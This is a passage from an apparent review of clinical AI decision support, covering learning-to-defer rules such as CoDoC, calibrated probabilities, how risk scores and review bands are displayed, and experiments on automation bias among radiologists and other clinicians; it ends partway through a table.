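The model in this example is badly calibrated, since only 20 percent of patients with scores near 60 have the disease. The rule still works because it uses outcomes at each score. Few past patients have the same score, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. The rule resembles the cost-based band in the previous section, but it uses the clinician's accuracy measured at every score and doesn't account for the clinician's time.

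Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. In the British programme, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
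| CoDoC with double reading, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The version that favours specificity needed 0.7 human readings per woman instead of 2.1. The reported reduction in false positives compared with double reading is 25 percent, but the rounded specificities in the table give about 20 percent.

These results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, are now mainly of historical interest. DeepMind calls the work theoretical. The researchers reused decisions that readers had made while reading every mammogram. Readers who saw only the deferred cases, and so a different mix of cancers, might decide differently.

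No prospective trial of CoDoC appears to have followed. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a prospective trial with 31,301 women, but the software in that trial excluded low-risk mammograms from human reading and did not learn when readers would do better than it would.

A more recent test was less encouraging. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that several radiologists had read with and without AI assistance, and pooled the different radiologists' readings into one. The model was right on 92.0 percent of findings, the radiologists on 91.9 percent, and the radiologists with assistance on 92.3 percent. A standard learned rule that chose between the model and the unassisted radiologists was right on 92.0 percent, no better than the model alone.

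Accuracy rose to 97.5 percent when the rule could also send a case to radiologists with AI assistance. But the rule did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. With only that input, it makes the same choice for every patient being checked for the same finding, so its choices can reflect who is better at each finding but not which patients are difficult. Such a rule could still be useful, and a hospital could write it on a single page.

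### Does any of this improve on a calibrated probability?

If a model is calibrated and a clinic has weighed the harms, the expected harm of a definite result depends only on the patient's probability. Another signal can still help if it separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients among those given the same probability. Suppose 1,000 patients all get 5 percent and 50 have the disease, so the model is calibrated for this group. The outputs of several networks agree for 800 patients, of whom 24 have the disease, and disagree for the other 200, of whom 26 have it. The actual risk is then 3 percent in the first group and 13 percent in the second, and a clinician who reviewed only the 200 would see more than half of the patients with the disease.

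The thyroid study is the most direct test of whether this happens in practice, and its results are unfavourable to disagreement. Sadib and colleagues repeated their procedure with a simpler signal in step 3: how far the average probability was from 0 or 100 percent, whichever was nearer. Averaged over every possible level of coverage, 3.1 percent of the accepted images had wrong labels with this signal, compared with 4.5 percent with mutual information. In the full procedure, the simpler signal sent 32.3 percent of images to review instead of 31.1 percent, and gave about 5 malignant nodules a "no biopsy" suggestion instead of 14. (The confidence intervals for the missed cancers overlap, so this last difference could be chance.)

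Mutual information ranks errors poorly, partly because it is zero when all the networks give 50 percent, even though half the labels will be wrong in those cases. The average of the ensemble's five probabilities still ranked errors a little better than a single network's probability did. Mehrtens and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons in which more elaborate measures of uncertainty did not consistently beat the confidence of a single network.

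There is some evidence on the other side. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) gave a learned rule the probabilities from 50 networks and measures of their uncertainty. To reach the same accuracy score for fluid around the lungs, this rule deferred 36 percent of patients, while a rule without the 50 networks deferred 69 percent. But the second rule lacked the networks' probabilities as well as the uncertainty measures, so the improvement may have come from better probabilities rather than from measuring disagreement. On these X-rays, all 50 networks gave the same label for every patient, so a rule that counted votes would have deferred nobody.

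Disagreement may be more useful as a warning about a whole population. When Sadib and colleagues moved to the second image collection, the share of images passing the stricter limit fell from about 50 to 21 percent. A clinic could notice such a fall within days, before it knows any diagnoses. But Sadib and colleagues compared disagreement with the plain probability only on the original images, so we don't know which is the better signal on unfamiliar ones. For a product that reports no probability, like the one at Stanford, disagreement may be the only signal.

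Conformal prediction usually adds no new information about the patient. With two possible diagnoses and the 30 percent cut-off from the example, the method lists both diagnoses for patients whose predicted probability is between 30 and 70 percent, and one diagnosis for everyone else. This is an ordinary review band centred on 50 percent, and its edges don't depend on how harmful each of the two errors is. The method may be more useful when there are many possible diagnoses, since a clinician can use a short list to decide which ones to investigate.

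CoDoC is useful because a patient's probability of disease does not show how well a clinician would read the image. The benefit depends on whether the clinician can improve on the program's reading. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial tuberculosis programs on chest X-rays from Dhaka, and it reduced false positives for three of them. The other two were much better than the radiologists. Even when the researchers fitted the rule to the test answers and allowed up to ten separate review bands, it could hardly improve on either program.

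The measurements of clinicians also seem to matter more than the sophisticated way CoDoC uses them. With plenty of past cases, a simple search for the two best cut-offs gave nearly identical results, and CoDoC's smoothing helped only when cases were scarce. Neither method solves the problem in the Boston example, because both use only the score and so treat an unfamiliar patient with a score of 99 percent the same as a familiar one with that score.

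A clinic with a calibrated model should therefore probably start with a probability band based on harms and on its own clinicians' accuracy. To check whether it should also review cases where the networks disagree, it can take past patients who got definite results, group those with similar probabilities, and compare error rates where the networks agreed and where they didn't. If the rates are about the same, reviewing the disagreements would mostly add work.

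## Should clinicians see a number, a word or a band?

After setting its cut-offs, a clinic has to decide what appears on the screen. Suppose a calibrated model gives a skin lesion a 12 percent probability of being melanoma. With the costs used earlier (90 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 2 for a review) and a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time, the single threshold is 10 percent and the review band runs from about 4 to 39 percent. The table shows seven ways to display this result.

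| Display | What it conveys | What it omits | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage: "Melanoma 12%" | How common melanoma is among such patients | What to do at 12 percent | "Probably harmless, so no action" |
| Score: "3 out of 10" | That the lesion is more suspicious than a 2 | The probability | "A 30 percent risk" |
| Binary flag: "Positive" | That the result is above the cut-off | How far above | "The patient probably has melanoma" |
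| Three-band label: "Review" | Who has to act next | Whether the risk is nearer 4 or 39 percent | "The model found nothing useful" |
| Ranked list: "1. Mole, 2. Keratosis, 3. Melanoma" | Which diagnoses to consider | How likely each one is | "Third place can be ignored" |
| Frequency: "Of 100 similar patients, 12 had melanoma" | That the number describes a group | What makes patients "similar" | "My patient is different, so this doesn't apply" |
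| Band plus number: "Review, 12% (band: 4 to 39%)" | The action and the risk | How uncertain the 12 percent is | "12 percent is exact" |

Clinicians have to know what a percentage refers to. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a case in which a program marked three regions on one woman's mammograms and labelled them 35, 35 and 10 percent. The two 35 percent marks were on different views of the same breast. Clinicians can't add these numbers up, and none of them is a probability for the woman as a whole.

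Scores out of 10 are easy to mistake for probabilities, so readers may take a 10 to mean that a finding is almost certain. *AI-Rad Companion*, a chest X-ray program, reports findings with confidence scores from 6 to 10. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* found that 70 percent of the program's reports of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) were wrong across all scores. At a score of 10, 36 percent were still wrong.

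A binary flag gives clinicians even less information. In an example from *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, a program has a specificity of 95 percent, but 63 percent of its flags are false alarms because only 3 percent of patients have an unsuspected blood clot in the lungs. The chest X-ray program in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* counts scores above 50 as positive. The researchers could not obtain the scores of 50 or below, so they couldn't check the program's calibration or try another threshold.

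The name of a middle band can mislead too. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* describes a test by Iris Chen's team at the University of California, Los Angeles, of a program that sorts mammograms by risk. According to Imaging Technology News (2025), the program found 74.4 percent of cancers and flagged 14.0 percent of women when only "elevated" results counted as positive. When "intermediate" results counted too, it found 94.0 percent and flagged 41.8 percent. The intermediate band therefore held about 28 percent of the women but only 20 percent of the cancers. A doctor would have been wrong to take "intermediate" to mean "somewhat worrying", because a woman in that band was about 30 percent less likely to have cancer than the average woman screened.

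Frequencies are clearer only if they count what the clinician needs to know. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians selected a treatment plan and saw how often doctors had chosen it for similar patients. If 80 of 100 similar patients received a drug, that figure shows how often doctors chose the drug but doesn't show how many patients it helped.

### Six problems with severity scores

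In radiology, the number on the screen is often a severity score on the manufacturer's own scale. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, list six reasons why radiologists struggle to use such scores:

1. Products use different scales. MammoScreen scores mammograms from 1 to 10, while iCAD's program uses percentages.
2. One product's scores can change. After a software update, an image that used to score 3 may score 2.
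3. Radiologists disagree about what a score means. One may want a biopsy at a score of 2 and another only at 3.
4. A radiologist's own interpretation changes with experience, possibly while the software is changing as well.
5. Radiologists don't know how the scores are distributed, so they can't tell whether a 3 is unusual among their patients or whether the training data had a similar mix.
6. Colours mean different things to different people, and some people can't tell them apart.

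Bernstein and colleagues propose showing two error rates beside each score. The hospital runs the software on its own past cases with known diagnoses and, for each possible score, calculates the false discovery rate among cases with that score or higher and the false omission rate among cases below it. In their example, a mammogram scores 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Beside the score, the radiologist sees that 98 percent of women with scores of 0.2 or more had no cancer, and that 0.24 percent of women with scores below 0.2 had cancer.

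This would help with differences between products and between software versions, if the hospital recalculates the rates after each update. But both rates are averages over many other patients. If risk rises with the score, a woman who scores exactly 0.2 has a risk between 0.24 and 2 percent.

In Yichang, for example, the false discovery rate for films scoring above 35 percent was 98.3 percent, meaning that 1.7 percent of them came from patients with confirmed tuberculosis. A doctor who applied that 1.7 percent to a film scoring 36 percent would overestimate the rate of confirmed tuberculosis about eightfold. The share of patients with similar scores who had the disease would be more useful, but a hospital needs more past cases to estimate it because each range of scores contains fewer patients.

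Bernstein and colleagues hypothesize that the two error rates would make radiologists more consistent and more accurate, mainly by reducing false positives. To test this, they suggest that radiologists read the same images twice, about 30 days apart, once with the score alone and once with the error rates added. Half would start with each version.

No such study appears to have been published since. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* plots both error rates against the share of mammograms that software could take over from radiologists. The plot could help a screening programme choose a threshold, but it doesn't show whether radiologists read better when they can see the rates.

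### What existing systems show

Most systems outside imaging show a bare probability. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 deployed systems described in papers published up to March 2024. They counted a system as deployed if clinicians used it, researchers had validated it in practice, or its developers had made it public. Their PubMed search excluded papers that mentioned images or imaging in the title or abstract, so the review covers little radiology software.

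| What the system showed | Systems |
|---|---|
| A number | 96 |
| A category | 64 |
| Both a number and a category | 33 |
| Some expression of uncertainty | 90 |
| Only a simple probability as that expression | 68 |

The figure of 90 counts even a bare probability, such as "risk of X = 70%", as an expression of uncertainty. Only 22 systems, or 17 percent, went further. Gray and colleagues cite six that used frequencies, such as "30 in 1,000 people like me", and six that put an interval around the result. They found only one system whose developers had tested how its "unsure" answers affected decisions, by checking whether those answers reduced the number of missed cases.

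Only 35 papers explained how the system turned its output into a category, and 17 of those used an arbitrary threshold.

A number can still be unclear when a category is added to it. Gray and colleagues entered a made-up patient into BASH-GN, a public tool for sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep), and got "30.9%" and "low risk". They point out that the number could mean 31 percent of similar patients have the condition, this patient has it on 31 percent of nights, or it affects 31 percent of the patient's time asleep. A sentence such as "of 100 similar patients, 31 have sleep apnoea" would make clear which meaning is intended.

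They also worry that this wording draws attention to an average when the doctor has to decide about one person. But the percentage describes an average too, and this wording only makes that obvious.

### Experiments that compare formats

In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, which is now mainly of historical interest. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatology trainees, to diagnose pictures of skin lesions with help from a neural network. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, the participants' accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77 percent when they saw the network's probability for each possible diagnosis. Seeing only a single probability of malignancy did not improve their accuracy.

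The two displays differed in content as well as in appearance. Readers who had to name the disease could take the top answer from the list of probabilities, but they could not work out from a malignancy score of 5 percent which harmless condition they were looking at. Amram, Cignoni and colleagues (2022), in *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, recommend showing probabilities for every diagnosis when the clinician has to name the disease, and a probability of malignancy for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to do a biopsy. That seems sensible, but the experiment is much better evidence for the list than for the malignancy score.

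*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared four ways of presenting a program's suggestions on the same task. Members of the public judged online whether skin lesions were cancerous, then saw the program's suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the suggestion alone or with the program's confidence, shown as a raw percentage, a recalibrated percentage, or the recalibrated figure as a frequency.

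The recalibrated percentage had no significant advantage over the raw one. People shown the frequency relied on the program more appropriately and were less inclined to favour their own first answer. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which frequencies also helped people judge when to trust a program but did not make their decisions more accurate.

This is some evidence for showing frequencies, but only weak evidence that calibration doesn't matter. On the 50 test images, recalibration reduced the average gap between the program's confidence and its accuracy only from 11 to 6 percentage points, so the original and recalibrated percentages may have looked much alike. The main experiment used 15 lesions, and the program was wrong about three of them. The participants also weren't clinicians, who have other information about the patient and may be used to percentages.

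People's preferences are a poor substitute for tests of understanding. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) cites a review of studies with the public in which people generally understood tables and pictographs better but preferred bar charts. In one study, leukaemia patients saw animated charts that "fill up" as positive even when the news was bad.

Clinicians may also like one feature but find the whole display tiring. *CURE-AI* criticises probabilities, error bars and heat maps for staying fixed while new test results change the patient's situation. A graph of risk over time could address this. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians rated such a graph 83 out of 100 for usefulness, the highest score of any feature. But they rated the whole system only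 64 for usability, and many found it unnecessarily complex.

### A 2 percent alert in the GP's surgery

GPs who use numerical alerts disagree about whether the numbers help. In the ERICA trial in England, software calculates a patient's risk of six cancers from the medical record. If the risk of any of them reaches 2 percent, the software interrupts the consultation and shows the percentage. National guidance recommends an urgent referral at 3 percent, and the lower trigger is meant to give GPs a chance to ask about other symptoms. In effect, there are three bands: no action below 2 percent, more questions between 2 and 3, and referral at 3 or above. But the alert shows a number, so the GP has to remember what to do at 2.4 percent.

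*Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools* (Burns, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 GPs who used the software. Some thought sharing the number made the conversation more open, and one felt obliged to share it because "it's their risk". Others considered it information for the doctor alone. The more common view was that percentages were unsuitable for patients, who might misunderstand them, become anxious or hold the doctor to an exact figure. GPs were more comfortable discussing the symptoms and risk factors behind the number.

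The GPs also wanted patients to take a referral seriously enough to attend, but to be reassured that cancer was unlikely. A risk of 3 percent supports both messages, since 97 of 100 such patients do not have cancer and the other three need a diagnosis quickly.

Some GPs doubted the number. The software can use only the symptoms that GPs enter as codes, and they tend to code the ones that already worry them, so it often warned about cancers they had already considered. Several expected to stop noticing the alerts over time. The GPs interviewed were volunteers who had only recently started using the software, and interviews can't show whether the alerts led to earlier diagnoses.

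A display can partly avoid the argument over who should see the number by showing details only on request. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight Dutch hospital clinicians and eight AI experts, who favoured a short summary with optional explanations. Clinicians wanted accuracy figures for the thresholds at which they make decisions, because they could not judge from the AUROC whether a result was good enough to act on. The experts wanted an uncertainty band that would show borderline cases. Participants disagreed about pop-up warnings, which some clinicians expected people to ignore.

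The ERICA software could show "ask about further symptoms" as the summary, with the percentage one click away and a separate page for patients if the GP wants to use it.

### Words and colours

"Low risk" has no fixed meaning. Gray and colleagues describe a tool that uses it for any probability below 50 percent, while English GPs are supposed to refer patients urgently at 3 percent. A clinician who sees only the words can't tell what range of probabilities they cover.

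Words for the middle band have a different problem, because they can describe the patient, the model or the next step. "Uncertain" suggests that the model's estimate is unreliable, but the patient at 12 percent could be in the review band even if the estimate were perfect, because a review is worthwhile at that risk. Radiologists and pathologists already use "indeterminate" for findings they cannot classify, so a reader might think that a doctor had examined the case. "Review needed" is probably the clearest, since it states the action without implying a cause.

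The display should state separately why a case needs review. "Review needed: 12% risk" and "Review needed: image unlike the training data" call for different responses. In the second case, the clinician has good reason to disregard the model's probability.

The word "certain" is also risky. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a system that leaves a mammogram to the software if an uncertainty measure is low enough. The system classed one woman's result as "certain" and would not have recalled her, but she had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. "Certain" meant only that the measure was below its cut-off. The same objection applies to the margin score and to labels such as "0.2 percent confident".

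There is little evidence on which words work best. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies of how AI systems communicate certainty. One compared "I'm not sure, but…" with "The answer is…", and none compared the three labels for a review band. *Advice from artificial intelligence* lists as a question for future research how best to display an AI system's confidence, such as with a range or a rating from low to high.

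Colour can make a band quicker to recognise, but designers often choose red and green. Bernstein and colleagues report that 8 percent of men and 0.4 percent of women of European descent have red-green colour-blindness. A group of ten men of European descent has a 57 percent chance of including at least one who is affected. Red and green also mean different things in different cultures and look different from one monitor to another, particularly as the monitors age.

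Even people with normal colour vision can misread the colours. Among the systems that Gray and colleagues reviewed, one uses green for low risk and another uses greener shades for smaller prediction error. In the second system, a confident prediction of a bad outcome would be green. Bernstein and colleagues recommend letting radiologists choose the colours of heat maps, or at least providing a legend. Writing the band's name beside the colour would also solve most of the problem with little extra effort.

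### When to leave the number out

A badly calibrated probability can do more harm than no probability. In Yichang, only about 4 percent of patients with scores above 75 percent had confirmed tuberculosis. Telling doctors that a number is "only a score" may not help much if it is still shown with a percent sign.

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, chose not to make the probability the main signal in a diagnostic system for Ugandan clinics. On average, the system's stated probabilities differed from its observed accuracy by 27.5 percentage points, and the errors were worst for the most critical conditions. The screen therefore ranks possible diagnoses and gives each one a bar and a label for how serious it is. The label is a good addition because it makes a dangerous disease in third place harder to overlook.

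The bars are harder to defend because their length is proportional to the probability, so a clinician can read roughly the same wrong number from them. The ranking has also had little testing. It put the correct diagnosis first in eight of ten test cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 49 and 94 percent.

Leaving out the number doesn't make a label correct. If the kidney disease models that Eniolade tested in Boston had shown only a band, they would still have labelled most patients "clear positive". Doctors would also have lost a clue that something was wrong, since very high percentages for patient after patient might have made them suspicious. Doctors need a probability to apply a patient's own threshold, as Birch and his co-authors recommend.

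Recalibrating the model on local patients is therefore better than hiding its output. If a hospital has enough past cases, it can replace "80%" with "of 100 patients here with similar scores, about 4 had confirmed tuberculosis". If it has too few, it should probably show only the recommended action, use cut-offs checked against local diagnoses, and store the raw scores, including those below the cut-off, so that someone can check the calibration later.

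## Do clinicians decide better when told that the model is uncertain?

A three-band scheme works as intended only if clinicians save time by relying on the clear results and think harder about the cases in the review band. Part of the scheme's appeal is that it might reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to look less carefully, because the machine has given a result. In an experiment described in Imaging Technology News (2023), wrong advice from software made radiologists at every level of expertise much worse at reading mammograms. Thomas Dratsch, who led the experiment, suggested in Medical Xpress (2023) that showing the probability of each output might help.

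Later experiments give little support to the hope that clinicians decide better when told that a model is uncertain. In some, clinicians who could see the model's uncertainty hardly changed their behaviour. In the experiment that most resembles a review band, they left more of the sick patients untreated.

### "The model defers to you"

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians from nine US states how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The 45 cases came from real hospital patients, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own treatment, so every case required three treatment decisions.

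Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned the clinician to one of two displays. One showed a score from 0 to 100 for each condition, even when the score was wrong. The other replaced every wrong score, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians in this group had to confirm that the message was not a sign for or against the condition before they could continue. The table covers only the decisions for which the second display withheld the score.

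| | No AI | Score shown (usually wrong) | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Untreated, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians who saw the message left about as many sick patients untreated as clinicians who saw a score that was usually wrong. With the same costs as in the earlier examples, this change in the reviewers' accuracy would eliminate the review band, because review would no longer be the best choice at any probability.

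Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily, which couldn't happen with a program that checks for only one disease. The clinicians noticed that the cases were hard, but this didn't make them more accurate. They rated the difficulty at 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI.

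The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, whereas a clinic using a real review band has only the model's output. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the difference, but only if it increased missed treatment without increasing unnecessary treatment.

### Should the clinician see the model's guess?

A deferral message did help in an earlier experiment with a simpler task. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people online whether each of 80 wildlife photographs contained an animal. A model had deferred on all of them. Each person saw 20 photographs with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, 20 with both and 20 with neither.

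People were right 61.9 percent of the time with the message alone and 58.4 percent with neither the message nor the model's guess. Bondi and colleagues think the message may have made people concentrate harder. Averaged across the results with and without the message, showing the guess lowered accuracy from 60.2 percent to 57.8 percent. Without the message, the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified.

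The harm depends on how often the guess is wrong. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. If the effects of 5.1 and 8.7 points stayed the same, showing the guess would raise accuracy once the model was right in more than 63 percent of deferred cases. In a review band from 4 to 39 percent, a guess of "no disease" would be right for at least 61 percent of patients and probably for many more. Showing it could make clinicians more accurate overall but also more likely to miss the sick patients the band is supposed to catch.

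The participants weren't clinicians, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other data or for experts. Their main measure was overall accuracy, which can hide a shift towards missed cases like the one among the hospital clinicians. The experiment is good evidence that the wording of a deferral affects decisions, but it does little to show which wording a hospital should use.

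### Showing how certain the model is

A system can show a result with a measure of certainty instead of withholding it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested this with 116 clinicians who distinguished melanomas from moles in magnified photographs. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the model's diagnosis, and then saw the diagnosis with an explanation and a calibrated measure of the model's certainty. They rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the model out of 10.

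| | Model certain | Model uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own confidence, certainty hidden | 7.54 | 7.47 |
| Clinicians' own confidence, certainty displayed | 7.82 | 7.69 |
| Trust in the model, certainty hidden | 6.74 | 6.67 |
| Trust in the model, certainty displayed | 6.95 | 6.96 |

Displaying the model's certainty increased the gap in clinicians' confidence between images on which the model was certain and those on which it was uncertain, from 0.07 to 0.13 points. The larger gap is statistically significant but too small to suggest that clinicians treated the uncertain cases very differently. Their trust in the model was the same whether it was certain or not. They even became more confident about the images on which the model was uncertain, probably because of the explanations.

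Accuracy was 72.3 percent with the diagnosis alone and 73.2 percent with the explanation and certainty added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the researchers added both features at once, the certainty display might have had an effect that the explanations cancelled out. The effect of showing certainty is also hard to isolate in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024). In that experiment, 28 clinicians judged breast ultrasound images with increasing amounts of information from a model, including probabilities and confidence levels. The extra information did not always improve their accuracy or trust, but everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

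The margin score, which turns a probability of 50.1 percent into "0.2 percent confident", has been tested even less directly. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without, 28 days apart. In the AI session, students gave their own diagnosis, then saw the model's diagnosis, its margin score and a heat map, and could change their answer. The model matched the original labels on 70 percent of the images, because the researchers wanted it to be believable but fallible.

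By those labels, AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same X-rays and found 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, which could be due to chance.

Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 indeterminate images. The model had learned from labels in the same public collection, so it moved students towards that collection's labels for images the panel couldn't classify. When the researchers counted all 23 as healthy, the benefit almost disappeared. A review band may contain many such images, so a study of clinicians' decisions there should check those decisions against something better than another reader's opinion, such as a biopsy or the patient's later health.

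The experiment doesn't show whether the margin score helped, because students saw it in every AI-assisted case. Baltay and colleagues did not ask students what they thought the score meant, and they acknowledge that students may have misread values near zero.

### Do clear results make clinicians less careful?

Relying on clear results is reasonable when they are right, but it can make errors harder to catch. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten NHS Breast Screening Programme readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged mammograms first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program that marked every region it scored at least 10 out of 100.

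The results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026, and AuntMinnie reports that the analysis covered 60 cases. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of them and wrongly marked 14 healthy women.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, cancers the software missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity, healthy women the software marked | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, cancers the software missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
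| Length of a fixation, cancers the software missed | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane attributes the lower sensitivity to readers searching the images less. This probably explains only part of the drop, because eye movements changed by just 4 to 6 percent while sensitivity fell by almost half. Readers may also have seen the cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

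The readers were also better at clearing healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked. One was the woman with the three marked regions described earlier. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area on her mammograms without AI, but only two did after seeing the program's scores. Low scores may have reassured the readers. They may also have been generally less willing to recall women in the second round, which would explain part of both changes.

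The drop in sensitivity applies only to cancers that the software misses, which are much rarer in practice than in this test. If the software missed 10 of every 100 cancers, a fall in sensitivity from 71 to 39 percent on those 10 would mean that readers missed about three more. They could make up for that by finding more than three extra cancers among the other 90.

Clinicians may well decide better when told that the model is uncertain. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. According to Technology Networks, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. If readers concentrate on what the software marks, they should do better when the marks are right and worse when the software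 misses something. A hospital that has radiologists check mammograms the software rates as clearly negative should therefore not assume that they will catch as many of the software's misses as they would without AI.

Asking clinicians whether they read scans less carefully when they use AI is unlikely to establish whether they do. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with a program that detects bleeding. Only four said they examined a scan less thoroughly when the program called it negative, and only two said they trusted the program when it contradicted them. These answers may be accurate, since fewer than half thought the program rarely missed important bleeds. But people may not notice when they look less carefully, and the survey did not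 measure how the radiologists read the scans.

### What radiologists do with a probability

The largest experiment on showing clinicians a model's probabilities found no average benefit (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from the records of 324 past patients, estimated the probability of each finding, and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Each radiologist worked with and without the patient's history, and with and without probabilities from CheXpert, an academic model. The researchers judged their answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

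The model ranked cases better than 78 percent of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the model's shrank by 18 percent, but their accuracy did not improve. Seeing the patient's history did reduce their average error, by 4 percent.

Seeing the model's probabilities helped radiologists when the model was confident that a finding was absent, but made them do worse when the probabilities were in the middle range. The probabilities also helped radiologists who would have been uncertain without them, but made those who were already confident that a finding was absent less accurate. Clinicians are supposed to think hardest about middle-range cases, so these results count against displaying the probability in a review band.

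Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the model's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. In simplified form, their model of the radiologists' behaviour is

final odds = radiologist's own odds × (likelihood ratio of the AI output)^b

The weight b is 1 for someone who gives the AI output full weight and less than 1 for someone who gives it too little. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability of disease at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. The AI output has a likelihood ratio of 3, but only because of the same shadow, so it adds no new information and the probability should stay at 25 percent.

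A radiologist who counts the shadow twice, with full weight, raises the probability to 50 percent. With a b of 0.5, the result is 37 percent, which is still too high. If the model had instead detected something the radiologist missed, 50 percent could be right and 37 percent would be too low. A radiologist who can't tell whether the model has detected the same shadow or something new will sometimes adjust the probability too much and sometimes too little.

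The researchers then calculated who should decide the case at each AI probability, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time. They found that for most patients, either the model or the radiologist should decide alone. Few cases should go to a radiologist who can see the model's output, though many more would if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

This supports sending uncertain cases to a clinician without the number, but the calculation uses readings from radiologists working without AI output and assumes they would read deferred cases the same way. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption and found that clinicians undertreated patients when they knew the model had deferred. A radiologist who normally sees a probability will notice when it is missing, even without a message about the deferral.

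The harm in the middle range also may not apply throughout a review band. A band from 4 to 39 percent includes probabilities below 20 percent, where seeing the number improved the radiologists' estimates. CheXpert dates from 2019, and with a more accurate model, more cases would probably go to the model alone.

### Should the clinician read first?

If clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the AI output, the output cannot influence their first reading. Pesapane recommends this to trainees as the easiest protection against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But clinicians can also anchor on their own diagnosis.

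*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared veterinary radiologists who saw a model's output immediately with others who recorded a provisional diagnosis first. There were eleven in the first group and eight in the second, and they checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The screen showed the model's score for every finding, with a red triangle beside scores of 60 percent or more.

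| | Output shown immediately | Output shown after a first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Finding recorded, score of 55 to 59 percent | 20% | 25% |
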